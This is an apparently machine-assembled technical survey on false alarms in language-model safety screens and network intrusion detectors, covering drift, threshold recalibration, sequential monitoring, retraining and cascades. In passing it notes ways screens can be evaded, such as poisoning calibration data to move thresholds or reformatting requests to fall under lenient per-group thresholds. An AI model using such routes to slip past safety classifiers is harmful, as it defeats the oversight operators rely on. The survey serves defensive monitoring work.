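A researcher who tests a commercial service and sees only a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a screen. If the screen sends flagged requests to another model, as Fable 5's does, a study that counts refusals could record a normal answer and miss the flag. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, as quoted by paddo, the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

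The prompts from these studies are more useful than the refusal rates because an operator can run them through a screen and count the flags. Sharma and colleagues did this with OR-Bench when they set their thresholds, allowing false positives to rise by at most 5 percentage points. But the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench were chosen or generated to provoke refusals, so they can reveal a screen's weaknesses but can't estimate its FPR on ordinary traffic. The competition prompts are closer to real defensive work, but they come from one event with its own mix of tasks.

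### A news digest that suddenly stopped working

Most users notice a false alarm only when a task that used to work fails. Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for the publisher O'Reilly, wrote a Claude skill file that read about a dozen technology news sites and summarised the day's important articles. After he had run it daily for a couple of months, it stopped with a message that Sonnet 5's safeguards had flagged it.

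Loukides started a new session with Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and the skill worked. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 also ran a very similar skill without trouble. When he asked Claude what had happened, it attributed the problem to the skill's descriptions of some sites, particularly a phrase about vulnerabilities, exploits and threat reporting in the description of Hacker News. Claude had written that description when it helped him create the skill.

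Loukides replaced the wording, but the original session kept returning the same error for every request, including one to save the corrected file. Sonnet ran the edited skill in a new session. Claude said the safeguards evaluate the whole conversation, so the original wording still counted against every later request.

A change in the filter, rather than drift in the requests, is a strong candidate for the cause of these false alarms. The harmless routine had worked for months, and the skill and its purpose were the same when the false alarms began. Anthropic had already changed the classifiers on Fable 5 in a way that affected routine coding. Loukides may also have moved to Sonnet 5 during those months, which could have brought a different filter.

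The traffic could have changed as well, because the skill read new articles every day. A day with several stories about a serious software flaw would put far more security vocabulary into the filter's input than a day of product announcements. That could push a conversation near the threshold over it, even if neither the skill nor the filter had changed.

Nothing in the account suggests that Claude could inspect the classifier's scores, so its explanation was a hypothesis based on the text of the skill. The successful repair doesn't confirm that hypothesis, because Loukides changed the wording and the session together. He would have needed to run the original wording in a new Sonnet session to find out which change mattered.

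The Haiku result shows that the block depended on more than the skill. The two sessions may have had different filters, different thresholds, or different articles or replies, and this result isn't enough to tell which difference was responsible.

### Isolating a change in the traffic

Running old benign inputs through the current filter shows whether the filter has changed. An operator who also keeps a frozen copy of the old filter can run both versions on benign traffic from both dates, and so measure how much each change contributed. Suppose the results are:

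| | Benign traffic from January | Benign traffic from July |
|---|---|---|
| January filter | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| July filter | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The FPR that users experienced rose by 3.0 percentage points, from 1.0% to 4.0%. Changing only the traffic would have added 0.4 points, and changing only the filter would have added 1.5. The remaining 1.1 points come from the two changes together, because the July filter is especially likely to wrongly flag the kinds of input that had become more common by July.

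The amount attributed to traffic therefore depends on the order of the comparison. An operator who ran only the July filter on both samples would attribute 1.5 points to traffic, nearly four times as much as with the January filter. Reporting all four rates, one for each filter on each sample, avoids this problem.

Freezing the filter means not changing the classifier's weights, the threshold, the instructions, the treatment of earlier messages or any second stage. A probe also needs the original language model, because a model update alone can raise the probe's FPR, as it did in Shire and Kim's test.

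Reviewers can't calculate a false positive rate if they label only the requests that the live filter flagged, and knowing which requests it flagged may influence their labels. They should take random samples of all traffic from both dates and label them under one written policy. Without a single policy, a change like Anthropic's decision to allow vulnerability finding could turn correct flags into false alarms between the two samples.

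Detecting a change in a very low FPR requires large samples. An operator needs about 47,000 benign queries from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.10% at the 5% significance level. For a specialist group whose FPR rises from 26% to 35%, about 400 from each date are enough. An operator that samples a badly affected group separately can therefore check it with much less labelling than it would need to check the overall average.

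Users can't freeze a company's filter, but they can keep the input fixed by saving a harmless one and resending it later. If Loukides had saved the articles from a day when the skill worked, he could have run the original skill on them in several new Sonnet 5 sessions. Consistent blocks would have suggested that the filter or the model had changed, while consistent success would have made the day's news or the session's history a more likely cause.

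## How false alarms grow as a baseline ages

To measure how a baseline ages, researchers have to run one frozen detector on traffic from many later dates. Some of the clearest measurements come from computer security, where detectors monitor network connections, system logs and logins for signs of intrusion.

### Detectors trained only on normal activity

Many of these detectors learn from normal activity alone, like the OOD screens described earlier. Some use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Training on normal traffic makes the network good at rebuilding normal traffic, and the score is the error that remains:

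s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is a list of measurements of a connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, and x̂ is the rebuilt version.

Another detector, DeepLog, treats a system's log as a sequence of event types. It predicts the next event from the ones before it and flags the actual event if it isn't among the nine most likely. This works much like a perplexity filter, with log events in place of words.

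Suppose a server has always started its database before its web service. If an update reverses the order, DeepLog may flag both events even though the update is legitimate. It will also flag any event type that was absent from its training data, because it can only predict types that appeared there. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) lists new network protocols, system updates and security patches among the common causes of such changes.

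Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave an early account of the underlying problem in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors despite years of research, when machine learning did well at tasks such as recommending products. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising familiar patterns than at picking out new ones. An anomaly detector needs a fairly complete description of normal activity, which is very hard to produce for network traffic because even the mix of applications can change unpredictably within hours. They also pointed out that an anomaly isn't necessarily an attack. They didn't measure how a baseline's age affects false alarms, and their argument implies that a fresh baseline can be incomplete too.

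### Eighteen weeks on a power grid

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* as the first study of normality shift in deep-learning anomaly detection for security. Normality shift is their term for a change in the distribution of normal data, which corresponds to drift when it develops after launch. They note that a detector trained only on normal data doesn't go out of date when attackers change their methods, but suffers more when normal activity changes.

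Han and colleagues tested this with a company that runs part of China's power grid. They collected logs from more than 20 devices between October 2021 and February 2022, trained a separate DeepLog detector for each device, and had an analyst label the alerts. The table gives the number of false alarms for three of the devices when the detectors were not updated. They chose these three because each of the others behaved like one of them.

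| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No significant shift |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | User numbers and file transfers |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | System update |

On device C, an update around week 9 changed the order in which services ran after a restart. Some operators had also started services and forgotten to stop them. False alarms rose 45-fold by week 9, then barely changed over the next nine weeks, although the baseline doubled in age. Han and colleagues describe the change on device B as closer to gradual drift, and false alarms there rose a further 63% between weeks 9 and 18.

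These counts could also rise because a device produced more logs, which is a real possibility for device B, where the number of users changed dramatically. But Han and colleagues also tested detectors they had updated in week 9. In week 18, the updated detectors raised 154 false alarms on device B and 98 on device C, 91% and 97% fewer than the originals. Most of the original detectors' false alarms therefore came from the stale baseline, not from the volume of logs.

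Device A's baseline held up much better, but its false alarms still increased more than fivefold. A statistical test of the whole score distribution can show no significant shift even when the few scores near the threshold change enough to matter to the analyst who reviews them.

### Gradual drift and sudden change

An operator who measures the FPR on only two dates can't tell gradual drift from a sudden change. In the earlier example, a new type of input that made up 5% of benign traffic raised the overall FPR from 1% to 2.45%. If the new type's share grows by half a percentage point each month, the FPR rises by about 0.15 points a month and reaches 2.45% after ten months. If a product launch brings in the whole 5% on one day, the FPR rises to 2.45% that day and stays there. Measurements taken at the start and after ten months would be the same in both cases.

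Han and colleagues also used three public datasets with longer records or more frequent tests, and these contain several patterns of change.

One dataset covers 214 days of logs from a supercomputer. In three successive tests, two to three weeks apart, a detector that was not updated raised 2,404, 903 and then 6,585 false alarms. Han and colleagues suggest that the logs are irregular because the machine's jobs varied. The shift was mostly in the order of events, though some new event types appeared and some old ones disappeared.

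Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell more steadily. The detector's F1 scores and error counts imply precision of about 60%, 50% and 27%. Precision fell in the second test despite fewer false alarms because there were far fewer real anomalies, about 940 compared with 3,750 in the first. A fall in precision therefore doesn't, on its own, show that a baseline has aged.

The second dataset contains ten years of traffic from honeypots, which are decoy machines, in and around Kyoto University's network. The detector was trained on traffic from 2007 and tested on traffic from 2011 to 2015. Han and colleagues found sharp shifts in 2011 and 2014, and slow change between the other years. For example, UDP, a basic internet protocol, made up about 1% of traffic until 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. Decoys attract unusual traffic, so ordinary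 networks may change less abruptly. The results for this dataset are AUROC values, not false-alarm counts.

In the third dataset, 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, some changes were temporary. One user logged in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A baseline from the first week would fit this user's fifth week better than the third, even though it would be older by then. Most of the drift affected scores in the middle of the range, far from the threshold, so it had little effect on the detector's performance.

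### When one missing day made the difference

In *METANOIA*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied a shorter period in more detail, using six datasets from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In these exercises, teams staged attacks on computers that also handled ordinary browsing, email and logins. Each dataset covers 142 to 247 hours. Their detector, also called METANOIA, keeps learning as it runs, while an earlier system, KAIROS, relies on a fixed set of past days. Both systems divide the record into 15-minute windows and decide whether to flag each one.

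The main comparison provides less evidence about ageing than the paper's emphasis on drift suggests. METANOIA's average precision was 43%, compared with 33% for KAIROS, but it raised only slightly fewer false alarms in total (40 compared with 44). Most of the precision gain came from correctly flagging more attack windows (33 compared with 24).

A smaller experiment provides better evidence about baselines. KAIROS treats the names of processes and files as more suspicious if they are rare in a set of reference days. Ying and colleagues changed only these days and tested the system on 6 and 7 April 2018:

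| Reference days | False alarms | Approximate FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 April | 1 | 0.6% |
| 3 and 4 April | 95 | 54% |
| 2, 3 and 4 April | 95 | 54% |

The false positive rates follow from the reported accuracy, which implies about 175 benign windows. Leaving out 5 April made the newest reference day only one day older, but the system then flagged more than half of the benign windows. Adding 2 April didn't help, so the number of reference days wasn't the problem. Some benign names probably appeared on 5 April and again on the test days, but not earlier. Gradual ageing could hardly have such a large effect in one day.

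Ying and colleagues say that METANOIA produces false alarms soon after the working environment changes and stops once the new environment is stable. They don't count false alarms by time since training, so the study doesn't give a rate of decay.

### An old baseline that held up

Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, report a case in which false alarms fell as a baseline aged. They collected several months of traffic from a large company's external network in early 2026, and experts checked the labels. They trained a classifier on benign traffic and attacks from the earlier months, then tested it on traffic from both the earlier and later months.

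They also simulated drift with two public datasets by splitting them by distribution instead of date. Only part of the traffic changes in the local simulations, while in the global ones new attacks appear and the whole distribution can change. The table gives the results for classifiers trained only on the original traffic.

| Test | FPR, original traffic | FPR, changed traffic | Attacks missed, original traffic | Attacks missed, changed traffic |
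|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local simulation, 2017 data | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 70.73% |
| Local simulation, 2018 data | 0.48% | 0.85% | 0.03% | 99.99% |
| Global simulation, 2017 data | 1.41% | 20.60% | 0.02% | 59.66% |
| Global simulation, 2018 data | 0.18% | 5.57% | 0.20% | 74.23% |
| Company network, by month | 3.25% | 1.57% | 5.04% | 10.94% |

On the company's later traffic, the old classifier's false positive rate fell by about half, but the share of attacks it missed doubled. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the classifier had improved.

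The reverse test helps explain the low false-positive rate. A classifier trained only on the later traffic flagged 0.79% of later benign traffic but 29.12% of earlier benign traffic. The range of traffic in the training data seems to have mattered more here than its age. The earlier months probably contained kinds of benign traffic that were rare or absent later, while the classifier trained on them could handle most later traffic. If those earlier kinds returned, the newer baseline would raise far more false alarms than the older one.

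The traffic also changed little. By the researchers' measure, only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections in the second month, or 3.2%, had shifted from the month before. If the same share of benign traffic shifted, even a classifier that flagged every shifted connection would see its false positive rate rise by only about three percentage points. Zha and colleagues expect most networks to change gradually, except during events such as a system migration or a major change in the business.

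The simulations are much harsher than this, especially the global ones. They show that a large change can cause many false alarms, but they have no time scale, so 20.60% is not an estimate of the FPR after any particular number of months.

### Does age itself matter?

A frozen detector's age matters only because its inputs have had more time to change. The power-grid and Kyoto results suggest that inputs often change in a few large steps, and that between these steps an old baseline works about as well as before.

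Age can still be a useful warning sign. Suppose that changes large enough to break a baseline happen at random, once every ten months on average. The probability that at least one has happened after t months is:

P(baseline broken) = 1 − exp(−t/10)

This gives about 45% after six months and 70% after twelve. Averaged over many screens, false alarms would seem to grow smoothly with age, even if each screen's FPR rose in sudden jumps. An operator could therefore use age to decide which screens to check first, but it would be a poor guide to the condition of any one screen.

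The speed of decay also depends on what the detector measures. Michel and colleagues score the stability of each feature of network traffic by how much it changes from one period to the next and how far it has moved from its starting point. The second part keeps slow, steady drift from being scored as stable. In one test, detectors that used stable features scored 0.60 on the researchers' measure of sustained detection at the last interval, compared with 0.38 for detectors that used standard traffic features. This suggests that two baselines of the same age can decay at quite different speeds, although the measure isn't an FPR.

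### What carries over to language-model screens

The basic mechanism should apply to any screen that scores unfamiliarity. Giving an AI agent a new tool is much like installing new software on a monitored computer, because every output of the tool may have a format that the baseline lacks. Such formats were a problem for some of the detectors that Liu tested. If a company connects such a tool, false alarms could jump that day, as they did after the update on device C. A slow increase in users who write in another language would produce a pattern more like device B's.

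The sizes of the increases probably don't carry over to input screening. DeepLog has a fixed list of event types and flags anything outside it, whereas a text encoder can place a new phrase close to familiar ones. Computer logs are also repetitive, so one harmless change in a startup routine can cause thousands of nearly identical false alarms. People vary their wording and subjects much more, which could make changes in chat traffic more gradual. Tool outputs are closer to logs in this respect.

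Screens trained on both benign text and attacks respond to learned cues more than to novelty, so new harmless text may not raise their false-positive rate at all. Of the network studies, the company test by Zha and colleagues is the closest match for these screens, and it showed a lower false-positive rate but more missed attacks.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides some direct evidence from text. It reports that a jailbreak detector trained on one month of labelled data declined in quality over the next nine months, although its false positive and false negative rates remained relatively low. The paper concludes that jailbreaks drift over time and warns that a deployed detector needs both error rates to be extremely small. The decline in overall quality could come from new attacks that the detector misses, changed benign prompts that it flags, or both, so it doesn't show how fast false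 alarms grow.

Researchers still know little about how quickly false alarms grow as a baseline ages in language-model screens. They could test this directly with timestamped collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat. They would freeze a screen and its threshold, label a random sample of benign prompts from each month under one policy, and report the monthly false-positive rate.

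## Detecting a shift and updating the screen

An operator can detect a change in traffic by comparing recent inputs with the baseline, without labelling anything. Finding out whether the change causes false alarms requires some labels, and most remedies require more.

### Comparing recent inputs with the baseline

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Mousavipour and colleagues use a permutation test on network traffic. An operator could apply it to a screen's scores as follows:

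1. Take 1,000 scores from the baseline and 1,000 from last week, draw a histogram of each, and measure the difference between the two.
2. Mix all 2,000 scores, deal them at random into two new groups of 1,000, and measure the difference again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. If the real difference is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

The test requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it responds to changes anywhere in the scores, including those far below the threshold that cause no false alarms. It can also miss a small change near the threshold, as happened with device A on the power grid.

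Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside a model, can reveal a new language or subject even when the scores haven't changed. Zha and colleagues do this for network connections. They group the baseline connections into clusters and set a distance limit equal to the average distance from a cluster's centre plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then divide the share of recent connections beyond the limit by the share of baseline connections beyond it.

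In one cluster of a simulated shift, 16% of the baseline connections and 74% of the changed ones were beyond the limit, a ratio of 4.6. Another cluster had a ratio of 297, but only one of its 2,696 baseline connections was beyond the limit, so a second one would have halved the ratio. Zha and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as evidence of drift and let the operator choose the cutoff. Two samples of unchanged traffic would give a ratio above 1 about half the time, so the cutoff should be well above 1.

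### Testing again and again

Suppose an operator runs a weekly test with a 5% risk of a false warning each time. Over a year of unchanged traffic, the chance of at least one false warning is about 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem with simulated data. A standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they computed it once, but soon exceeded it when they recomputed it as data arrived.

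Sequential methods avoid this problem. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on a method that treats monitoring as a series of bets with imaginary money. For each new input, let p be the share of earlier scores that are at least as high. A bet that scores have risen multiplies the money by:

1.5 − p

An unusually high score with p = 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48, and a low score with p = 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. If traffic hasn't changed, all values of p are equally likely and the bets break even on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 100 times its starting value is then at most 1%, no matter how long monitoring lasts, so the operator can use that level as a warning.

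The delay depends heavily on the size of the shift. If all scores rose by one standard deviation, the money would grow a hundredfold after about 20 inputs. If only 5% of inputs scored one standard deviation higher, bets of this size would lose money, and even the best smaller bet would take about 4,500 inputs to reach the same hundredfold growth.

The basic method warns of any lasting change, whether or not it matters. Prinster and colleagues add weights that allow for mild changes in the inputs. In their hospital example, a shift towards much older patients causes a warning, but a shift towards younger patients, whom the training data covers well, does not. The scores in this version depend on the correct labels, so a screen operator would need them to use it in full.

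### Why a rising flag rate is ambiguous

The flag rate needs no labels either, but it combines false alarms with correct flags. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic:

flag rate = (1 − π) × FPR + π × TPR

In the earlier example, tripling the number of attacks raised the flag rate from 1.79% to 3.37%. The same rise would occur if attacks stayed at 100 in 10,000 inputs and the FPR rose from 1% to 2.6%. An operator who responded by raising the threshold would be right if the FPR had risen, but would let more attacks through if the number of attacks had tripled.

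Score and embedding tests can't tell a benign shift from a wave of attacks, because both change the distribution of inputs. Labelling a random sample of flagged inputs usually shows which has occurred. In the attack wave, 71% of flagged inputs are attacks, compared with 24% after the benign shift, so 100 labels are enough to distinguish them.

The same labels give a close estimate of the FPR if nearly all traffic is benign. Otherwise, the operator needs a random sample of all traffic, as described earlier.

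Estimating missed attacks requires reviewing many more inputs. During the attack wave, 60 of the 9,663 unflagged inputs are attacks, so a random sample of 500 would contain about three.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore changes that don't affect performance. They call a shift harmful if it raises a model's error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. An influx of innocent French questions is harmful by this definition if it causes enough false alarms, even though the users mean no harm.

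Their method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower confidence bound on the error rate since. It gives a warning when:

lower bound since deployment > upper bound before deployment + tolerance

The lower bound stays valid no matter how often the operator checks it, and the method assumes nothing about how the inputs change. It does need correct labels for at least some of the new inputs, but these can arrive late.

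In a test with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and moved the digit in the rest. Moving the digit was the only change that consistently raised the classifier's error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three. With photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

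For a screen, the monitored error could be a false alarm on a benign input. An operator who monitors only false alarms would overlook a shift that lowers the false positive rate but lets more attacks through, so the operator should also monitor missed attacks.

When traffic drifts, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose an FPR stays at 1% for ten months and then jumps to 4%. With a tolerance of one point, the average takes another five months to reach the 2% threshold, even with perfect measurement. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a faster alternative that starts a new test at every time point, but it limits how often false warnings occur, not the chance of ever getting one. Larger increases in error are quicker to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method.

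Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the labelling by having another model label most of the data. They use a small set of correct labels to remove its bias:

estimated error = error according to the model + average correction from the labelled sample

For example, suppose a large model estimates that a screen wrongly flags 3% of recent inputs. If the model's estimate is 4% on a sample where human reviewers find 3%, it is one percentage point too high, so the corrected estimate for recent inputs is 2%.

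They tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one correct label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. Their method gave a warning at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the correct labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a further adjustment, the warning came at about step 450. These warnings were only modestly earlier, and the test didn't involve an input screen.

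### Recalibrating on recent traffic

The simplest remedy is to reset the threshold using recent benign inputs. This assumes that the next inputs will resemble the recent ones.

Of the statistical remedies, this one has the best evidence for language-model screens. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues described earlier, it brought FPRs close to the 5% budget, though detection fell for most detectors. With a 1% budget, the five detectors' FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%.

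Resetting a threshold doesn't help much if the calibration data lack the kinds of inputs that cause false alarms. Shire and Kim reset the thresholds of two public detectors using their benchmark's validation data, then tested them on difficult benign prompts in unfamiliar formats. Both detectors still raised false alarms. DeBERTa-PI flagged every prompt at both its default threshold and the new one of 0.986, so only a threshold even closer to the maximum score could have let any through.

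### Attacks in the calibration data

Recent traffic also contains some attacks. Suppose an operator wants an FPR of α and treats all recent inputs as benign, but a fraction ε of them are attacks that score above every benign input. The threshold flags the top α of the set, and the attacks take up ε of that. The FPR on benign inputs is then:

FPR = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With 10,000 inputs and a 1% budget, the threshold flags the top 100. If 50 of the inputs are attacks, the other 50 flags fall on 9,950 benign inputs, for an FPR of about 0.5%. This is lower than the operator intended, so weaker attacks may get through.

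Once ε reaches α, the threshold moves into the range of the attack scores. If 200 of the 10,000 inputs are attacks, the 100 highest scores all belong to attacks, and the other 100 attacks score at or below the threshold. The new threshold would flag only half of the attacks and no benign inputs, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would think the update had worked very well.

Attacks with low scores do far less damage. If all 50 attacks scored below the threshold, the FPR would be 1.005%. Real attacks have a mix of scores, so the FPR would be somewhere in between. An attacker who can influence the calibration data may also try to move the threshold.

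Cleaning the calibration data by removing everything the current screen flags also removes the benign inputs with the highest scores. If the operator recalibrates on what is left, the threshold falls a little with each update. With unchanged traffic and a 1% budget, the FPR after n thresholds would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 11% after twelve. The calibration set should therefore include the false alarms, so someone has to separate them from the attacks among the flagged inputs.

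### Weighted thresholds

An operator may have a well-labelled calibration set with the wrong mix of inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration example gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio, which is how common that type of input is in new traffic divided by how common it is in the calibration set. The threshold is then the lowest τ for which:

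(total weight of examples with s(x) ≤ τ) / (total weight of all examples + weight of the new input) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a calibration set has 950 English messages and 50 French ones, but half of new benign traffic is French. Each French message gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each English one a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If French messages tend to score higher, the threshold rises.

The method assumes that the correct label for a given text stays the same and that the calibration set contains every type of input that appears in new traffic. If the calibration set had no French messages, the method would have none to give extra weight to.

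Uneven weights also make the threshold less certain. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the French example this is about 190, so the 1,000 messages are about as informative as 190 equally weighted ones. Formal guarantees can be more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 for a rare group and 0.99 for everyone else. A guarantee based only on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, although only the rare group has that ratio.

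The operator usually has to estimate the ratios, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The training needs no labels for intent, but any attacks in the new traffic affect the estimates. The classifier might also separate the two almost perfectly, which would produce extreme weights and a very small effective sample.

### Thresholds that adjust after every input

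Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the shift. Their method changes the working false-alarm budget after each result. For a screen, the rule would be:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target FPR, αₜ is the budget that sets the current threshold, and γ is the step size. The error errₜ is 1 if the screen flagged the last benign input and 0 if it let the input through.

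With a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and a step size of 0.005, one false alarm lowers the working budget from 1% to about 0.5%, which raises the threshold. Each benign input that passes raises the budget by 0.005 percentage points, so 99 of them cancel one false alarm. After 100,000 benign inputs, the average FPR is guaranteed to be within about 0.2 points of the target, however the traffic changes.

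The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Three false alarms in a row would push the working budget below zero, and the screen would then flag nothing, not even attacks, until about 100 benign inputs had passed.

The rule also requires the operator to know whether each flagged input was benign. If the operator counts every flag as an error, the method controls the overall flag rate rather than the false-alarm rate. If attacks then make up 10% of traffic and the target flag rate is 1%, the screen could flag at most about a tenth of the attacks in the long run, so its protection would be weakest during an attack wave.

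There seems to be no published test of weighted or adaptive thresholds on a language-model input screen.

### Separate thresholds for languages and input types

The operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each language, or for chat messages, code and tool outputs, so that no one group gets most of the false alarms. This works if the screen can identify the group reliably and if harmful inputs in each group still score clearly higher than benign ones. That gap doesn't seem to exist for some languages in HaloGuard.

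*SpecGuard*, the hidden-trigger detector described earlier, provides some indirect evidence that setting a separate threshold for each task could correct much of the mismatch. Its scores for harmless inputs differ between tasks, but its AUROC was still 0.874 on summarisation, a harder case.

Setting a threshold for a small group is difficult in practice because each group needs at least 299 benign examples for a 1% budget. Twenty groups would need about 6,000. An attacker may also be able to translate or reformat a request so that it falls under the most lenient threshold.

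### Retraining without forgetting

If the scores themselves are the problem, the operator has to retrain the screen. Training only on recent data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns the new patterns but loses the old ones. Several methods from network security therefore keep a selected part of what the model learned before.

The large reductions in false alarms that Han and colleagues measured on the power grid came from a method called OWAD. It first compares the old and new score distributions. If they differ, it selects a small set of old and new examples that together represent the new distribution, so an analyst has less to label. During retraining, it penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old data. Mousavipour and colleagues point out that OWAD needs clean normal data for the update, which is hard to obtain.

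METANOIA, the self-updating detector by Ying and colleagues, keeps a memory of unusual but apparently harmless processes. It leaves out any process with a suspicious history, such as contact with a suspicious file. The full system caught 95% of attack windows and averaged 6.7 false alarms per dataset. With continual updating alone, it caught every attack window but averaged 340 false alarms. KAIROS, which uses a fixed baseline, averaged 7.3, so frequent updates alone are not an improvement.

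The memory contained no attack processes in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, the logs didn't record how processes start other processes, so the system couldn't spread suspicion from one process to another. Twelve attack processes entered the memory, and the system missed one of three attack windows.

Zha and colleagues compared several retraining methods on simulated shifts. The table shows the results for the global shift in the 2017 data. A-NIDS generates synthetic traffic resembling the old traffic, SSF keeps a small set of representative examples, and DriftXpert, Zha and colleagues' own method, keeps the new model's internal features close to the old model's.

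| Method | FPR, old traffic | Detection, old traffic | FPR, changed traffic | Detection, changed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.4% | 100.0% | 20.6% | 40.3% |
| Plain retraining on new data | 3.6% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 98.3% |
| OWAD | 2.7% | 80.4% | 36.4% | 35.7% |
| A-NIDS | 2.7% | 64.3% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| SSF | 9.2% | 99.0% | 39.7% | 57.0% |
| DriftXpert | 2.3% | 75.4% | 2.2% | 98.8% |

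Plain retraining solved most of the false-alarm problem, but the classifier stopped detecting nearly 90% of the old attacks. Even with DriftXpert, it stopped detecting about a quarter of them. OWAD and SSF produced more false alarms on the changed traffic than the classifier with no update. OWAD's results on the power grid were very different, perhaps because OWAD was designed for detectors trained only on normal activity. Zha and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than the competing ones.

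Mousavipour and colleagues avoid manual labelling by training the model on labels it generates itself. They report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. However, about 98% of the normal examples in one of their later datasets were synthetic, so results on that dataset are weak evidence about false alarms on real traffic. Self-generated labels can also preserve errors, because a model that mistakes a new kind of benign input for an attack will train on that mistake.

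The available studies don't test any of these network methods on a language-model screen. The closest evidence is from *JailbreaksOverTime*, which retrained a jailbreak detector every week on the detector's own labels. This reduced the share of attacks missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Because the false positive rate was fixed, the result shows that retraining can keep up with new attacks, but not how well it prevents false alarms.

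### Sending uncertain inputs to a stronger model

A cascade can reduce false alarms without a new threshold or new training data if the second classifier handles the new inputs better than the first does. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested cascades on language-model traffic, with the good results described earlier.

Suppose the first classifier escalates 1% of benign inputs and the second wrongly flags 5% of those, for a final FPR of 0.05%. If a shift raises the escalation rate to 10% and the second classifier still wrongly flags 5% of escalated benign inputs, the final FPR rises to 0.5%. That is far below the 10% FPR of the first classifier alone, but it is ten times the earlier rate, and the operator pays for ten times as many calls to the second classifier on benign traffic. If the second classifier learned the same misleading cues as the first, the FPR would rise further.

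A cascade doesn't help with attacks that the first classifier scores too low, since they never reach the second. But a jump in escalations is an early sign of a shift, and the second classifier's decisions can serve as provisional labels. The operator could use these labels to estimate how many of the extra escalations are benign, correcting the labels' bias with a small human-labelled sample, as in the method by Zhang and colleagues.

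## What the false alarms cost and when updating pays

Most traffic is benign, so even a screen with a very low FPR can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a screen receives 10 million benign requests and 100 attacks a day, catches 90% of the attacks and has an FPR of 0.1%. It flags 90 attacks and 10,000 benign requests, so about 0.9% of its 10,090 flags are correct.

Suppose a tenth of the benign traffic changes and the false positive rate on that tenth rises to 5%. The screen then flags 50,000 benign requests from that tenth and 9,000 from the rest. The same 90 attacks bring the total to 59,090 flags, of which only 0.15% are correct. The users whose traffic changed send 10% of benign requests but get 85% of the false alarms.

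### Why rare attacks make most flags wrong

If π is the share of attacks in the traffic, then:

share of flags that are correct = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula to a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and had an FPR of one in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. With an FPR of one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct.

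Catching more attacks barely raises the share of flags that are correct. In the opening example, catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would raise it from 0.9% to 1.0%. To make half the flags correct, the operator would need a false positive rate of about nine in a million, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

The result depends heavily on the number of attacks, which is an assumption here. With 10,000 attacks a day, about 47% of flags would be correct before the shift and 13% after it.

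### The work of reviewing flags

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied the nine-person security team of a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. From 2020, an automatic system handled some of them.

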